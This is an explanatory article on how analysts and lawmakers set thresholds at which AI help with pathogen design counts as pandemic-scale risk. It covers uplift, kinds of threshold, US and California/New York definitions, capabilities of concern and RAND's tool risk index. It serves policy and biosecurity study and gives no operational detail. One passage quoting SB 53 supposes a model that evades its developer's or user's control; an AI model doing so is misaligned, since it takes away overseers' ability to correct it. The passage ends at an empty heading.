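# When AI help with pathogen design would count as a pandemic-scale risk, and how analysts have tried to set the threshold

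## AI help with biological design, and why analysts want a threshold

Biologists use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the scientific literature, plan experiments, predict the shapes of proteins and design new ones. Much of the knowledge behind this work is dual-use, meaning that it can help people treat a disease or cause one. Almost any AI system that helps biologists could therefore help somebody dangerous a little, but banning every such system would greatly hinder medicine and prevent mostly trivial contributions to harm. Policy analysts, national academies and AI companies have instead tried to set a *threshold for concern*, a stated point at which they judge AI help with biology dangerous enough to call for a new response. They are concerned with pandemic-scale harm, which spreads between people and causes deaths or damage across many countries.

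The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University stresses that biological harm is already possible without AI, even for non-experts. An AI system that only repeats what a library offers changes little, so analysts try to measure *uplift*, which is what the system adds to a stated baseline such as internet search. CSET also advises policymakers to assess actors and scenarios individually, because a safeguard that stops an amateur may do nothing against a well-funded laboratory.

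### Two kinds of AI system

A *general-purpose model*, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, handles many subjects through language. It can explain a paper, write code or act as an agent, which means it plans a multi-step task, runs other software and adjusts its plan as results come in. A *biological design tool* is narrower. Its developers train it on biological data, such as genetic sequences, to predict or propose biological molecules or sequences. Its output may make sense only to a specialist.

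In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a 2024 essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead used a somewhat wider category that also includes platforms for automating laboratory work. Such tools already contribute to vaccine development and cancer therapy, and Halstead judged that most of them present limited risk. The worry is that certain kinds might help someone design a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly than any known one. At the time, it was hard to say how much those kinds added to the danger because nobody had published a risk assessment of them.

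The two kinds of system also differ in who builds them and who can get them, which matters a great deal for what a threshold can achieve. A handful of technology companies build the leading general-purpose models and usually control access to them, although some companies release their models' weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run and alter a copy. Biological tools come from many research groups in many countries, cost much less to develop, and are mostly free for anyone to download and modify.

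### Wider access and worse harm

Most of this discussion uses a distinction from *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, in which Sandbrink (2023), a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, argued that language models and biological design tools carry different dangers. Language models mainly make existing knowledge easier to access and use, so more people could do what only trained people can do now. Design tools mainly raise the worst harm possible, because they extend what the most skilled groups can make.

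Sandbrink's diagram of the idea ranks everyone in the world by the biological harm they could do. At present, most people could do none, and a very small number could do harm on a large scale. In the diagram, language models somewhat increase the harm people could do across the whole range but barely change the maximum, while design tools raise the maximum. With both together, the maximum rises and a significant number of people become able to cause harm close to it. The diagram holds the number of people constant and illustrates the argument without using data, so it doesn't estimate how much any real system has changed what people can do.

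A threshold for the first danger has to mark the point at which untrained people can do what experts already can, while a threshold for the second has to mark the point at which experts can do something nobody could do before. The remedies also differ. Sandbrink thought access controls could work against people of modest skill, who may be opportunists and are unlikely to get round them. Against states and well-resourced groups, which often have legitimate access to the same tools, Sandbrink put more trust in intelligence work, law enforcement and stronger norms against biological weapons.

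Sandbrink also argued that very few people want to cause the greatest possible harm, and that designing an enhanced pathogen would still be original research that takes skill, time and resources, even with AI. In 2023, Sandbrink thought the risks from language models needed urgent action, while those from design tools were mostly still in the future and ill-defined. The article ended with a warning that the two kinds of tool might become harder to tell apart as people combined them.

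In 2024 Halstead wrote that novices were unlikely to use biological tools successfully, because the tools required both scientific knowledge and programming skill, and general-purpose AI systems were not yet mature enough to make up for what novices lacked. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief dated 31 July 2026, deals only with the risks that arise when AI agents operate biological tools. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members develop the most advanced AI systems.

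The brief keeps Sandbrink's two dangers but no longer assigns each to a different kind of system. Agents may lower the barriers to entry by reducing the expertise a user needs, even if they don't advance biology. They may also raise the ceiling of harm when sophisticated users direct them to coordinate several tools on a harder design problem. Either effect can come from pairing a general-purpose model with a design tool, and an evaluator who examines only one of them may miss it. This makes it hard to set a threshold for a single product, because the model and the tool might each fall below the threshold but cross it together.

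The Frontier Model Forum based its categories on conversations with experts and called them preliminary, so its brief is better evidence of what developers worry about than of what agents can do. RAND, an American research institute, has more direct evidence. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents and found that they could carry out initial interactions with biological tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. Designing something with a tool takes much more than choosing and starting it, and the RAND team recommended testing design ability separately.

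Legitimate science has seen the same change. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, coding agents had opened computational biology to a much wider group of researchers by spring 2026, and progress was outpacing governance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert consensus that improving AI is lowering the expertise required for biological misuse. That consensus doesn't establish how far the required expertise has fallen, which analysts need to know to set a threshold.

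General-purpose models have also begun to do work that normally belongs to specialised tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design protein structures and sequences through reasoning and code. Such models would be hard to classify under a policy that sorts systems by type.

### A design on a computer and a living agent

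A biological design is a file that describes a molecule or a sequence, together with a prediction of how that molecule or sequence would behave. Unlike a living agent, a design cannot grow, infect or spread. CSET calls AI-enabled designs "digital predictions" that cause no physical harm until someone produces them. The prediction may also be wrong, and nobody can be sure until a laboratory has tested the physical result.

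OpenAI's work on harmless proteins gives one measure of that gap. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes the results. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins, and specialised models then supplied the sequences and picked the candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. The original paper on a leading specialised tool had reported a 19% success rate. A second experiment involved an easier task, reworking parts of existing antibodies and similar molecules, and about two thirds or more of the new versions attached.

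The size of the gap therefore depends on the task, and it can be large even after software has discarded the weakest candidates. The test was also easier than designing a pandemic-scale pathogen, because each protein had a single job, whereas a pathogen has to survive, multiply and spread from person to person. A high score for design on a computer is therefore weak evidence that somebody could produce a working agent, but it is still some evidence, because better predictions leave a laboratory with fewer failures to work through.

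Where to place a threshold along this path is a matter of judgement. A threshold at the design stage would give early warning but also many false alarms. Requiring physical proof may delay the warning until it is too late, and producing the proof could itself be dangerous. Halstead argued that testing a design tool carries a similar danger because it might create new dangerous knowledge, whereas chatbot tests usually check whether the chatbot can pass on dangerous knowledge that experts already have. Halstead proposed instead that governments review what scientists had already published about each tool and keep the resulting assessments private.

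### Risk, capability and proxy thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sorted the limits in use by what they measure.

A *risk threshold* sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. For example, a town might refuse permission for new houses wherever the chance of a flood that would fill the ground floor is above one in a hundred each year. Safety regulators use much smaller numbers. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold directly addresses what the public cares about, but it requires a believable estimate of the risk. Aviation estimates draw on a long record of flights and failures, but no similar record exists for pandemics that AI helped to cause. Koessler and her co-authors consider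 present estimates of AI risk highly unreliable.

A *capability threshold* is a limit defined by what an AI system can do or help with. A driving test works in a similar way, because the examiner checks whether a learner can steer, stop and give way rather than estimating the probability that the learner will one day crash. For AI, analysts list *capabilities of concern*, which are general classes of ability that could contribute to a pandemic. Capability is easier to assess than risk, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the ability, whether they can get access to the model, and how well prepared society is.

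A *proxy threshold* is a limit on something that is easier to measure than capability and is meant to stand in for it. A weight limit on a bridge works this way, because the engineer cares about strain on the structure but a driver can know only what the lorry weighs. In AI the usual proxy is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once that number passes 10<sup>25</sup>. Developers can estimate the number fairly easily and forecast it early in development, before there is a finished model to test.

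Computation is an imperfect proxy for capability, because better data and better model designs can make a model more capable without more computation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this point and therefore treats computation as an initial metric for finding models that need closer evaluation. The proxy is even less reliable for biological tools, because they differ so much from one another. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Halstead counted three publicly known models that appeared to exceed it, but had no particular reason to think they were the most dangerous.

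Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute, risk and capability thresholds together. Computation serves as a first filter. To set the capability threshold, a company or regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit without added safeguards. Everyday decisions rest mainly on this threshold. The risk estimate is still unreliable, but making it earlier lets people argue about it before a product launch depends on the answer. In 2024 the three researchers found that companies mostly skipped this stage, considering whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm but paying less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants.

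### What a threshold is for

A threshold has no effect until someone attaches a decision to it. The mildest decision is to test more, perhaps with outside evaluators. A developer may also limit certain functions to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, or withhold the model altogether. Or it may have to notify a regulator that can veto a release or must approve it. Analysts use the term *if-then trigger* for an observable event paired in advance with a specific response.

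The case for setting a threshold early is that a company that has spent heavily on a model has strong reasons to judge the remaining risk acceptable once the results are in. A limit it published beforehand makes that conclusion harder to reach, but Koessler and colleagues concede that it also gives the company a motive to produce a low risk estimate. Governments and developers accepted the general idea at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation.

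That undertaking suits companies that run their own models and can change who uses them at any time, but it fits design tools poorly. Once a research group has published a tool for download, it can't withdraw the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards, so any decision about access has to come before publication. Halstead thought governments might eventually need to require approval before release for the highest-risk tools.

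## What makes a biological harm pandemic-scale

Anyone who wants to reserve the strictest rules for AI that could help cause a pandemic first has to decide which harms count as pandemic-scale. Definitions draw on spread between people, the number of deaths or the cost, geographic reach, and likelihood, but they combine these elements differently, and some leave one out.

Spread is the main reason analysts treat pandemics separately from other disasters. A toxin can harm only the people the released amount reaches, whereas an infection multiplies in each new host, so a small release can cause a large outbreak. That outbreak can also become worldwide. The virus that causes COVID-19 had reached nearly every country by March 2020, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. A mild infection, though, can spread around the world and kill few people. Official definitions also include likelihood, which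 describes the danger rather than the harm itself, because they are used to classify research or AI models before anything has gone wrong.

### What researchers mean by the term

*AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, a 2024 comment in *Nature* by Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and RAND, urged governments to decide faster which risks deserve most attention and what testing and mitigation those risks require. At the time, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI were assessing how well GPT-4o helped people with standard laboratory tasks. The comment counted this among a handful of such efforts and argued that much more was needed. It called on governments to draw on decades of experience in "reducing pandemic-scale risks in biological research". The comment uses "pandemic-scale", a term from laboratory oversight, to identify the risks that should take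 priority.

In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) proposed that evaluators concentrate on work that could cause new human pandemics, similar epidemics in animals or plants, or other widespread environmental harm. They chose these harms because people may have little chance to stop them once they begin, and the effects could be global. They set no minimum number of deaths.

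The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, were concerned in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) with "transmissible biological threats that could pose significant epidemic- and pandemic-scale consequences". This condition is narrower on spread, because a threat has to be transmissible, but looser on reach, because an epidemic can stay within one country. The committee also examined toxin design, mainly as a simpler problem to compare with the design of agents that copy themselves.

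### US policy on enhanced pathogens

American rules for laboratory research are more exact. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defined a pathogen with pandemic potential as one "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread in a human population" and likely to cause moderate to severe disease or death. A pathogen with *enhanced* pandemic potential was one that experiments had made more dangerous, so that it might significantly threaten public health, the working of health systems or national security. A wild pathogen could therefore meet only the first definition.

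Under the definition, a result counted only if experts expected it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excluded results that were technically possible but highly unlikely. The definition covered spread, severity and likelihood, and implied reach with the word "wide", but it gave no number of deaths or countries.

On 20 July 2026 the White House replaced that policy with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in certain listed ways and could have "significant negative societal consequences". Such consequences are substantial harm to at least one critical system, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions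 that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity.

The new definition keeps almost the same test of likelihood but no longer requires wide spread among people, and it has no casualty figure. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a harm is substantial, although the official summary (2026) from ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies, describes the policy as "a single, clear standard".

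The 2026 policy is current, but the government is phasing it in. The National Institutes of Health's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, kept projects the agency had flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency's own requirements were ready. The 2026 policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up an independent review body, until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions, and until 16 January 2027 to adapt their own rules. It governs federally funded research, and the White House acknowledged that stopping all such work in the United States would take further legislation.

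The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when researchers use AI models to design new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to make a computer-designed agent that would meet the definition. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House would convene a group to monitor AI in biology instead of banning its use in hazardous projects. Federal policy therefore sets its limit after an agent is designed but before it is made, which is later than an early-warning threshold for AI would need to be.

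### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California and New York have put numbers into law. California's SB 53 (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a *frontier model*, a very large general-purpose model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things in that incident:

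- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person had committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law in September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures and specifies that a fall in share prices is not property damage. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's starting date as 1 January 2027.

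Neither law requires an agent that spreads. Both include chemical and nuclear weapons, and a toxin released in a single building could kill 51 people. The billion-dollar test doesn't require any casualties.

The casualty figure is a political choice with no basis in how diseases spread. It was more than 100 people in an earlier version of SB 53 that a California State Assembly committee analysed. A low figure makes sense for these laws because they impose fairly light duties. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use, and report serious incidents. Neither law forbids releasing a model simply because it poses such a risk. A legislature that wanted to block releases using the same definition would have to consider whether 50 injuries justified doing so.

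The laws also cover only models trained on broad data using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a specialised biological design tool would usually fall outside them, however much harm it could help cause.

### Four hard cases

The table compares these definitions using cases that have some features of a pandemic but lack others, which makes the differences clearer. The laboratory accident in the table involves a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. Because the US policies govern research, their columns show whether the policies would cover work that could lead to the harm.

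| Case | Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues | U.S. Government, 2024 (enhanced pathogens) | U.S. Government, 2026 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A toxin kills many people but does not spread | Generally no | No, but a lower category covers toxins | Yes, if the harm is substantial | Yes, above 50 people, if a model helped with a weapon |
| An outbreak dies out locally | Only if it could have become a pandemic | Only if the pathogen could have spread widely | Yes, if the harm is substantial | Yes, above 50 people, if a model helped with a weapon |
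| An epidemic strikes livestock or crops | Yes, if widespread | No, but a lower category covers agriculture | Yes, if the harm is substantial | Yes, above $1 billion, if a model helped with a weapon |
| A legitimate laboratory has an accident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

A toxin attack can be a catastrophe for a city, but it isn't pandemic-scale. A toxin can't replicate, so rescuers and investigators deal with a limited event.

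A local outbreak shows why it matters whether a definition is based on the event or the pathogen. Suppose an infection makes 200 people in a town seriously ill and then disappears, either because it spreads poorly or because the town is remote and health officials act quickly. Under a definition based on casualties, both cases are classified the same way. The 2024 policy classified pathogens by what they were likely to be capable of, so the town's remoteness and the quick response would not have changed the classification. Classifying the pathogen suits an AI threshold better, because the threshold has to work before any outbreak, but it replaces a number that officials can count with a prediction that experts may dispute.

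Disease in livestock and crops can count as pandemic-scale if "pandemic" means uncontrolled spread, but not if it means spread among people. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues chose the first meaning. The 2024 policy limited its highest category to human disease, which makes the category easier to apply but leaves out a livestock or crop epidemic that could cause hunger. Under the state laws, dead animals and ruined harvests are property losses, but lost export sales fit that wording less easily. The earlier version of SB 53 referred to "damage to rights in money or property", which might have covered more of those lost sales.

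An accident can do as much harm as an attack. In The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Dangers of AI and Biosecurity*, Thomas Inglesby, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, said people might explore the limits of AI models with good intentions, for instance to understand why a virus spreads so well. Experts hotly debate the size of the risk of a catastrophic laboratory accident, according to Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026). Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues wanted evaluators to consider high-consequence risks "regardless of human intent".

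The state laws depend on the word "weapon", which neither defines. A pathogen that a scientist made for research and released by mistake is hard to call a weapon. The laws cover the deliberate poisoning of 51 people, but they might not cover an accident that started a worldwide pandemic, unless the model had also escaped control or acted without oversight.

### Whether the worst harm should come first

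Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argued for concentrating on the worst outcomes because evaluators can't test an AI model for every possible biological accident or misuse, and trying to would sacrifice too much scientific knowledge and disease preparedness. *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 policy article from the Johns Hopkins group, similarly proposed that mandatory rules for advanced biological models should address large-scale dangers.

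The reaction to the 2026 policy suggests that the drawbacks of a wide definition are a real concern. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease and biosafety experts warned that the policy's restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. They were criticising a funding ban on laboratory research, not limits on AI.

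A pandemic can have a higher expected death toll than a smaller attack even if it is much less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack killing 100 people has a one in ten chance in a given year, and a pandemic killing ten million has a one in 10,000 chance. Multiplying each chance by its death toll gives an average of 10 deaths a year from the attack and 1,000 from the pandemic. With those death tolls, the pandemic remains the larger expected harm unless the attack is at least 100,000 times as likely.

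Nobody has a reliable figure for the real ratio. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called a fast-spreading killer pathogen plausible but not likely. It also reported a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities by 2030 at 12%. That figure is a collective opinion about a category much broader than pandemics, so it can't be used as the ratio.

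In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argued that AI safety work concentrates too much on a lone terrorist with a virus. They wanted more attention to states and organised groups, and to "more probable" threats, including chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread. Each threat involves different technical steps, so a test for pandemic risk can't be used to assess the others. They also argued that someone who explores a chemical attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological one, in which case a system that reacts only to pandemic threats would miss an early warning.

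Hersman and Nelson gave no probabilities, but their ordering is believable given the National Academies' 2025 judgement that AI tools could help design simple molecules such as toxins but not a self-replicating virus. Nabi (2026), in *Biodefense Blind Spot*, criticised American strategy for treating natural pandemics and deliberate attacks as one problem. A government has to find out who was responsible for an attack but not for a natural outbreak, so two events of the same size may need different responses.

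The best reply to this objection is that a policy can reserve its strictest rules for pandemic-scale harm and still cover smaller harms. Under the 2024 policy, research institutions and funding agencies oversaw work on listed toxins and agricultural diseases, and work on enhanced pandemic pathogens could also need review by a federal department. An AI policy could likewise have separate tests for smaller attacks and stronger restrictions for pandemic-scale risks. This reply works only if someone carries out the tests for smaller attacks. Hersman and Nelson found that some companies published tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but gave no details about chemical or improvised explosive attacks.

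## Which capabilities are said to mark the line, and how they are scored

A threshold for AI has to work long before anyone falls ill. Analysts therefore start with the pandemic-scale harm a regulator wants to prevent and reason backwards to the capabilities of concern, which are the AI abilities that could contribute to that harm.

A threshold has to specify how much of each capability is too much, as well as which capabilities count, because many useful biology models have a little of each one. For example, a model that helps vaccine researchers understand why a virus spreads has an ability that would appear on almost any list of those capabilities. Analysts have made far more progress in identifying the capabilities than in deciding how much of each is too much.

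### Capabilities borrowed from laboratory policy

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues based the capabilities in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) on existing US rules for laboratory research. After decades of debate among biologists and officials over which experiments could endanger the public through accident or misuse, those rules set out categories of research that needed review. For each category, the group described an AI ability that could lead to the same kind of result. These abilities broadly concern how easily a disease agent spreads, how much harm it does and how well existing defences work against it.

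Biological AI models either speed up laboratory work or replace part of it with calculation. If officials want to review an experiment because of its likely result, they have much the same reason to review a model that helps someone reach that result more easily. The group therefore thought AI developers could build on the existing laboratory categories, especially since biologists had already criticised and revised them over many years.

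The comparison is imperfect. A reviewer of a research proposal can ask what the scientist intends and approve or refuse each experiment separately, but a developer can't know what every user will ask of a released model. An evaluator therefore has to consider everything the model could do, including its intended uses.

The group listed these capabilities as examples and didn't claim the list was complete. By its count, researchers had fully achieved and scientifically validated only one of them by early 2025, though several others were under active development. Most of the list was therefore a forecast of what might become dangerous. An early-warning threshold needs such forecasts, but nobody had yet seen most of these abilities at a dangerous level.

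The group gave priority to the abilities that matched the highest category of the 2024 US research policy, which covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy that replaced it in July 2026 no longer requires wide spread among people, so anyone who keeps the group's priority today has to defend it by the size of the possible harm, not just by citing the federal rules.

### Why the list names abilities and not pathogens

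Governments have often controlled dangerous biology with lists of named pathogens. These lists are easy to follow because a laboratory either holds a listed organism or doesn't. Pannu and colleagues accepted that lists remain useful for export controls and for restricting access to the organisms.

They thought lists suited AI badly because a list contains what experts already know about, while advanced design tools might help produce something new. A list can also give officials a false sense of security about everything not on it. Expert panels had made similar complaints for well over a decade. In 2006, a National Academies panel concluded that it was futile to predict exactly how a future terrorist or hostile state would misuse biology.

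A test based on capability can cover a threat that nobody has named, but it is harder to apply consistently than a list of viruses. Evaluators may well disagree on whether a model's predictions about viruses are accurate enough to be dangerous, while inspectors will usually agree on whether a freezer contains a listed virus.

The group put pandemic potential first partly to keep this problem manageable. Ordinary laboratory safety, by contrast, pays more attention to common, less serious accidents. Pannu and colleagues defended their choice by arguing that an infection that spreads unchecked can overwhelm health systems, and that the measures needed to contain it also cause harm. They also noted that attempts to restrict scientific information face practical and legal difficulties, so they wanted evaluators to "use a scalpel rather than an ax" and focus on the few abilities that could contribute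 to the worst outcomes.

### From a named ability to a measurement

The capabilities in the 2025 paper are deliberately generic, and the group said the next step was to turn them into standard tests. Evaluators can give a chatbot written questions, but many biological design tools take sequences or structures as input, so evaluators have to give them computational tasks instead. At the time, most evaluation methods had been built for language models, and the group knew of no published outside assessment of the biosecurity risks of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

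Different evaluators can repeat computational tasks and get comparable results, which is harder when a test depends on an expert's impression. The group also pointed out that testing models doesn't presuppose that they are dangerous. It would be very useful to learn from standard tests that the vast majority of biological models could not meaningfully do any of the worrying things.

A good computational score is only weak evidence that an agent would work, and testing it in a laboratory could itself be dangerous. The US government therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which substitute a harmless task for a harmful one. The proxy has to resemble the dangerous task closely enough to be informative without creating much risk of an accident.

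Pannu and colleagues wanted developers to link evaluation results to thresholds set beforehand, which they defined as decisions about "what degree of capability increase poses an unacceptable level of risk". They didn't propose a threshold value for any capability. They asked for thresholds that scientists agree on and regular updates as evaluators learn more. These requests conflict slightly, because it is harder for outsiders to hold developers to a threshold that the developers often revise.

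### What AI tools could design in 2025

How urgently anyone needs those values depends on what the tools can already do. In 2025, the National Academies committee examined this by comparing three design problems of increasing difficulty: a single molecule such as a protein, a change that makes an existing pathogen more harmful, and an entirely new virus. It studied only specialised biological tools, not chatbots.

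The committee found that AI tools could design simple molecules, an ability that medicine already uses but that someone could also use to cause harm. A useful drug has to be possible to manufacture, reach the right part of the body and act on its target without disturbing much else. The tools of the time could meet one or a few such requirements, but meeting an arbitrary number of them at once was still an unsolved problem. Scientists also still had to make and test the molecules.

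Changing an existing pathogen predictably was much harder. Some AI models could predict individual traits of a virus, but so could some older methods that use no AI, which matters for judging uplift. A trait such as the ability to spread depends on many interactions within the pathogen, with the host and with the environment, and can change over time. The committee judged that current models could not capture this very accurately.

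The committee judged that AI tools could not design a new virus able to copy itself. Its narrower formal conclusion was that AI tools could not at that time be used to design and build a new agent that would replicate and spread with epidemic or pandemic potential.

The main reason was a lack of data. The committee compared the problem with predicting the shapes of proteins, which AI has done very successfully. Developers trained those models on several hundred thousand structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and these structures were exactly what the models had to learn to predict. Scientists had nothing similar for the traits that make a pathogen dangerous. The data they did have were patchy and often contained errors, and they had only a limited understanding of how such traits arise.

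The committee raised a second possible obstacle that better data might not remove. Small differences at the start of an evolutionary process can produce large differences later, as small disturbances can in the weather. If a newly designed virus is unpredictable in this way, even an excellent model would forecast its behaviour poorly. The committee offered this only as a possibility and based its formal conclusion on the gaps in knowledge and data. A shortage of data can ease within a few years, so the conclusion may not hold for as long as it would if it rested on inherent unpredictability.

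The committee also thought that physical production would remain a bottleneck however good the design models became. It said governments should monitor developments including much more accurate prediction of how pathogens behave, AI design of complete replicating agents, and advances that would reduce the need for laboratory testing. It separately recommended pairing such developments with responses in advance, which is an if-then trigger. The committee gave no numerical thresholds for these developments, so officials would still have to decide how accurate a prediction must be before it counts.

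The findings describe technical ability, which is only part of risk. For the rest, the committee referred to the National Academies' 2018 framework for judging threats from synthetic biology. Its four factors are how usable a technology is, how well its product would work as a weapon, what resources and expertise an attacker would need, and how far authorities could limit the damage. AI might greatly improve design and leave the other three factors almost unchanged. With a threshold based on design ability alone, analysts would then record a large advance even though the overall danger had risen only modestly.

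The finding about viruses has since needed an update. *Artificial Intelligence used to design brand new viruses* (Gallagher, 2026), a BBC report from August, described 16 AI-designed viruses that replicate in the laboratory. They infect bacteria and pose no threat to people. AI can therefore now help design a working virus, but the result doesn't show that it can design one able to cause a pandemic.

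The wording of a threshold therefore matters. If a government had drawn its line at the design of any self-replicating virus, harmless research with possible medical uses would have crossed it. The same research would not have crossed a line drawn at viruses able to spread between people, but that line would also have given no warning that design ability had improved.

### Scores and cut-offs

Even with a list of capabilities to look for, evaluators still need to judge how worrying their findings are. RAND published a risk-scoring tool for this in February 2026. Evaluators use it to score five functions, each for impact and for likelihood of success. Likelihood matters because an AI system may attempt something with serious consequences but usually fail.

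The RAND researchers state that cut-off scores still need evidence or consensus. The tool can help people compare AI systems consistently, but they can't yet use it to decide which score should trigger a restriction.

Researchers cannot set a threshold for AI systems by comparing how many pandemics result from systems with different scores. Doctors can choose the blood pressure at which to begin treatment because researchers have followed many patients with different readings and recorded who later had a stroke or heart attack. For AI, studies of smaller steps, such as how well people complete harmless laboratory tasks with AI help, can narrow the disagreement, but someone still has to judge how much those steps contribute to a catastrophe.

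The remaining option is expert consensus, which is a reasonable basis for a rule as long as everyone remembers that the cut-off is a shared judgement. Expressing that judgement as a number can make it look more exact than it is. Consensus is also hard to reach when experts can't see the same results. Some companies have kept the content of their biosecurity tests private because they fear that publishing it would spread dangerous information. Pannu and colleagues suggested that governments build secure, private systems through which developers could share their tests with one another and with officials.

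The same group expected capabilities of concern to improve together to some degree, and called for research on how closely they are linked. If closely, several worrying scores may all reflect one underlying advance, and an official who treats them as separate warnings will overestimate the danger. The link could also be useful, since improvement in an ability that is safe to test might indicate improvement in one that isn't.

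### The Global Risk Index

RAND has also worked with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to grade existing tools. Their Global Risk Index resembles the reviews of published research that Halstead recommended to governments. Halstead noted that researchers at the think tank had suggested the same thing.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation by a RAND Europe researcher, describes how the team scored the tools. The team defined eight categories of tool, from protein engineering to vaccine design and laboratory automation, and its search found 1,131 tools. It then assessed 57 of the most advanced on their maturity, their availability and the capabilities that somebody could misuse, and combined the results into a composite score that placed each tool in one of three bands.

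According to RAND's project page, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the team put 13 of the 57 tools it graded (23%) in the Red band, which indicates high concern. It put another 15 in the Amber band, which calls for a case-by-case follow-up assessment. About half of the tools needed no immediate action.

The figure of nearly a quarter can't be extended to all biological AI tools, because the team picked the 57 for being advanced. Most of the other thousand or so may well be less capable. A Red grade also doesn't prove that a tool could help cause a pandemic. Zakaria described the index as a way to decide which tools deserve deeper assessment, including interactive and computational testing. The grades work best for setting the order in which tools are assessed, and a government that banned tools based on the grades alone would skip that assessment.

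The composite score also differs from a pure capability threshold because it accounts for availability. Two tools with the same abilities could receive different grades if one is easier to obtain. This makes sense for setting priorities, since a tool that many people can get is a more pressing problem. But it means that an unchanged tool's grade could change when its developers release it more widely.

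More than 60% of the Red tools (at least eight of the 13) were open source, so the team graded most of them after a release that nobody can reverse. Zakaria also stressed how widely the work is spread. Developers in 76 countries produced the full set of tools, and developers in 24 countries produced the 57 that the team graded, so a national regulator that adopted the index could apply it to only some of the developers.

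Zakaria acknowledged that grading tools one at a time can also miss the risk added when someone connects a tool to a general-purpose model or an agent. The boundaries between biological design tools, broader biology models and general-purpose AI are blurring, and a rigid classification can miss combinations of them.

### A continuous version of the index

Most of the 57 tools appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a one-time index will soon be out of date. RAND described existing assessments, including its own, as mostly static and descriptive, and is developing a successor called the Risk Index Observatory.

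Under the plan, software would search the web for new biological tools, and a specialised language model would read their technical descriptions and screen them. Experts would then review the tools that seem most important. RAND intends to publish summaries on an open website and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted government users, a compromise between informing the public and avoiding drawing attention to the most worrying tools. Halstead had wanted governments to keep such assessments entirely private.

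The Observatory should shorten the time between a tool's release and its first assessment. Some delay will remain, because the software will find a tool only after its developers have described it somewhere. In the first screening, a language model may also miss an ability that the description barely mentions.

A second part of the project, a calculator that RAND plans to build, could help earlier. Developers would enter their model's characteristics and how they intend to release it, and receive a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. A careful research group could use it before publication, when it can still change its release plans. However, the calculator relies on honest answers and its use is voluntary, so it is least likely to influence developers who don't want guidance. RAND has made clear that it will not work as a safety certificate.

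### Computation as a substitute for capability

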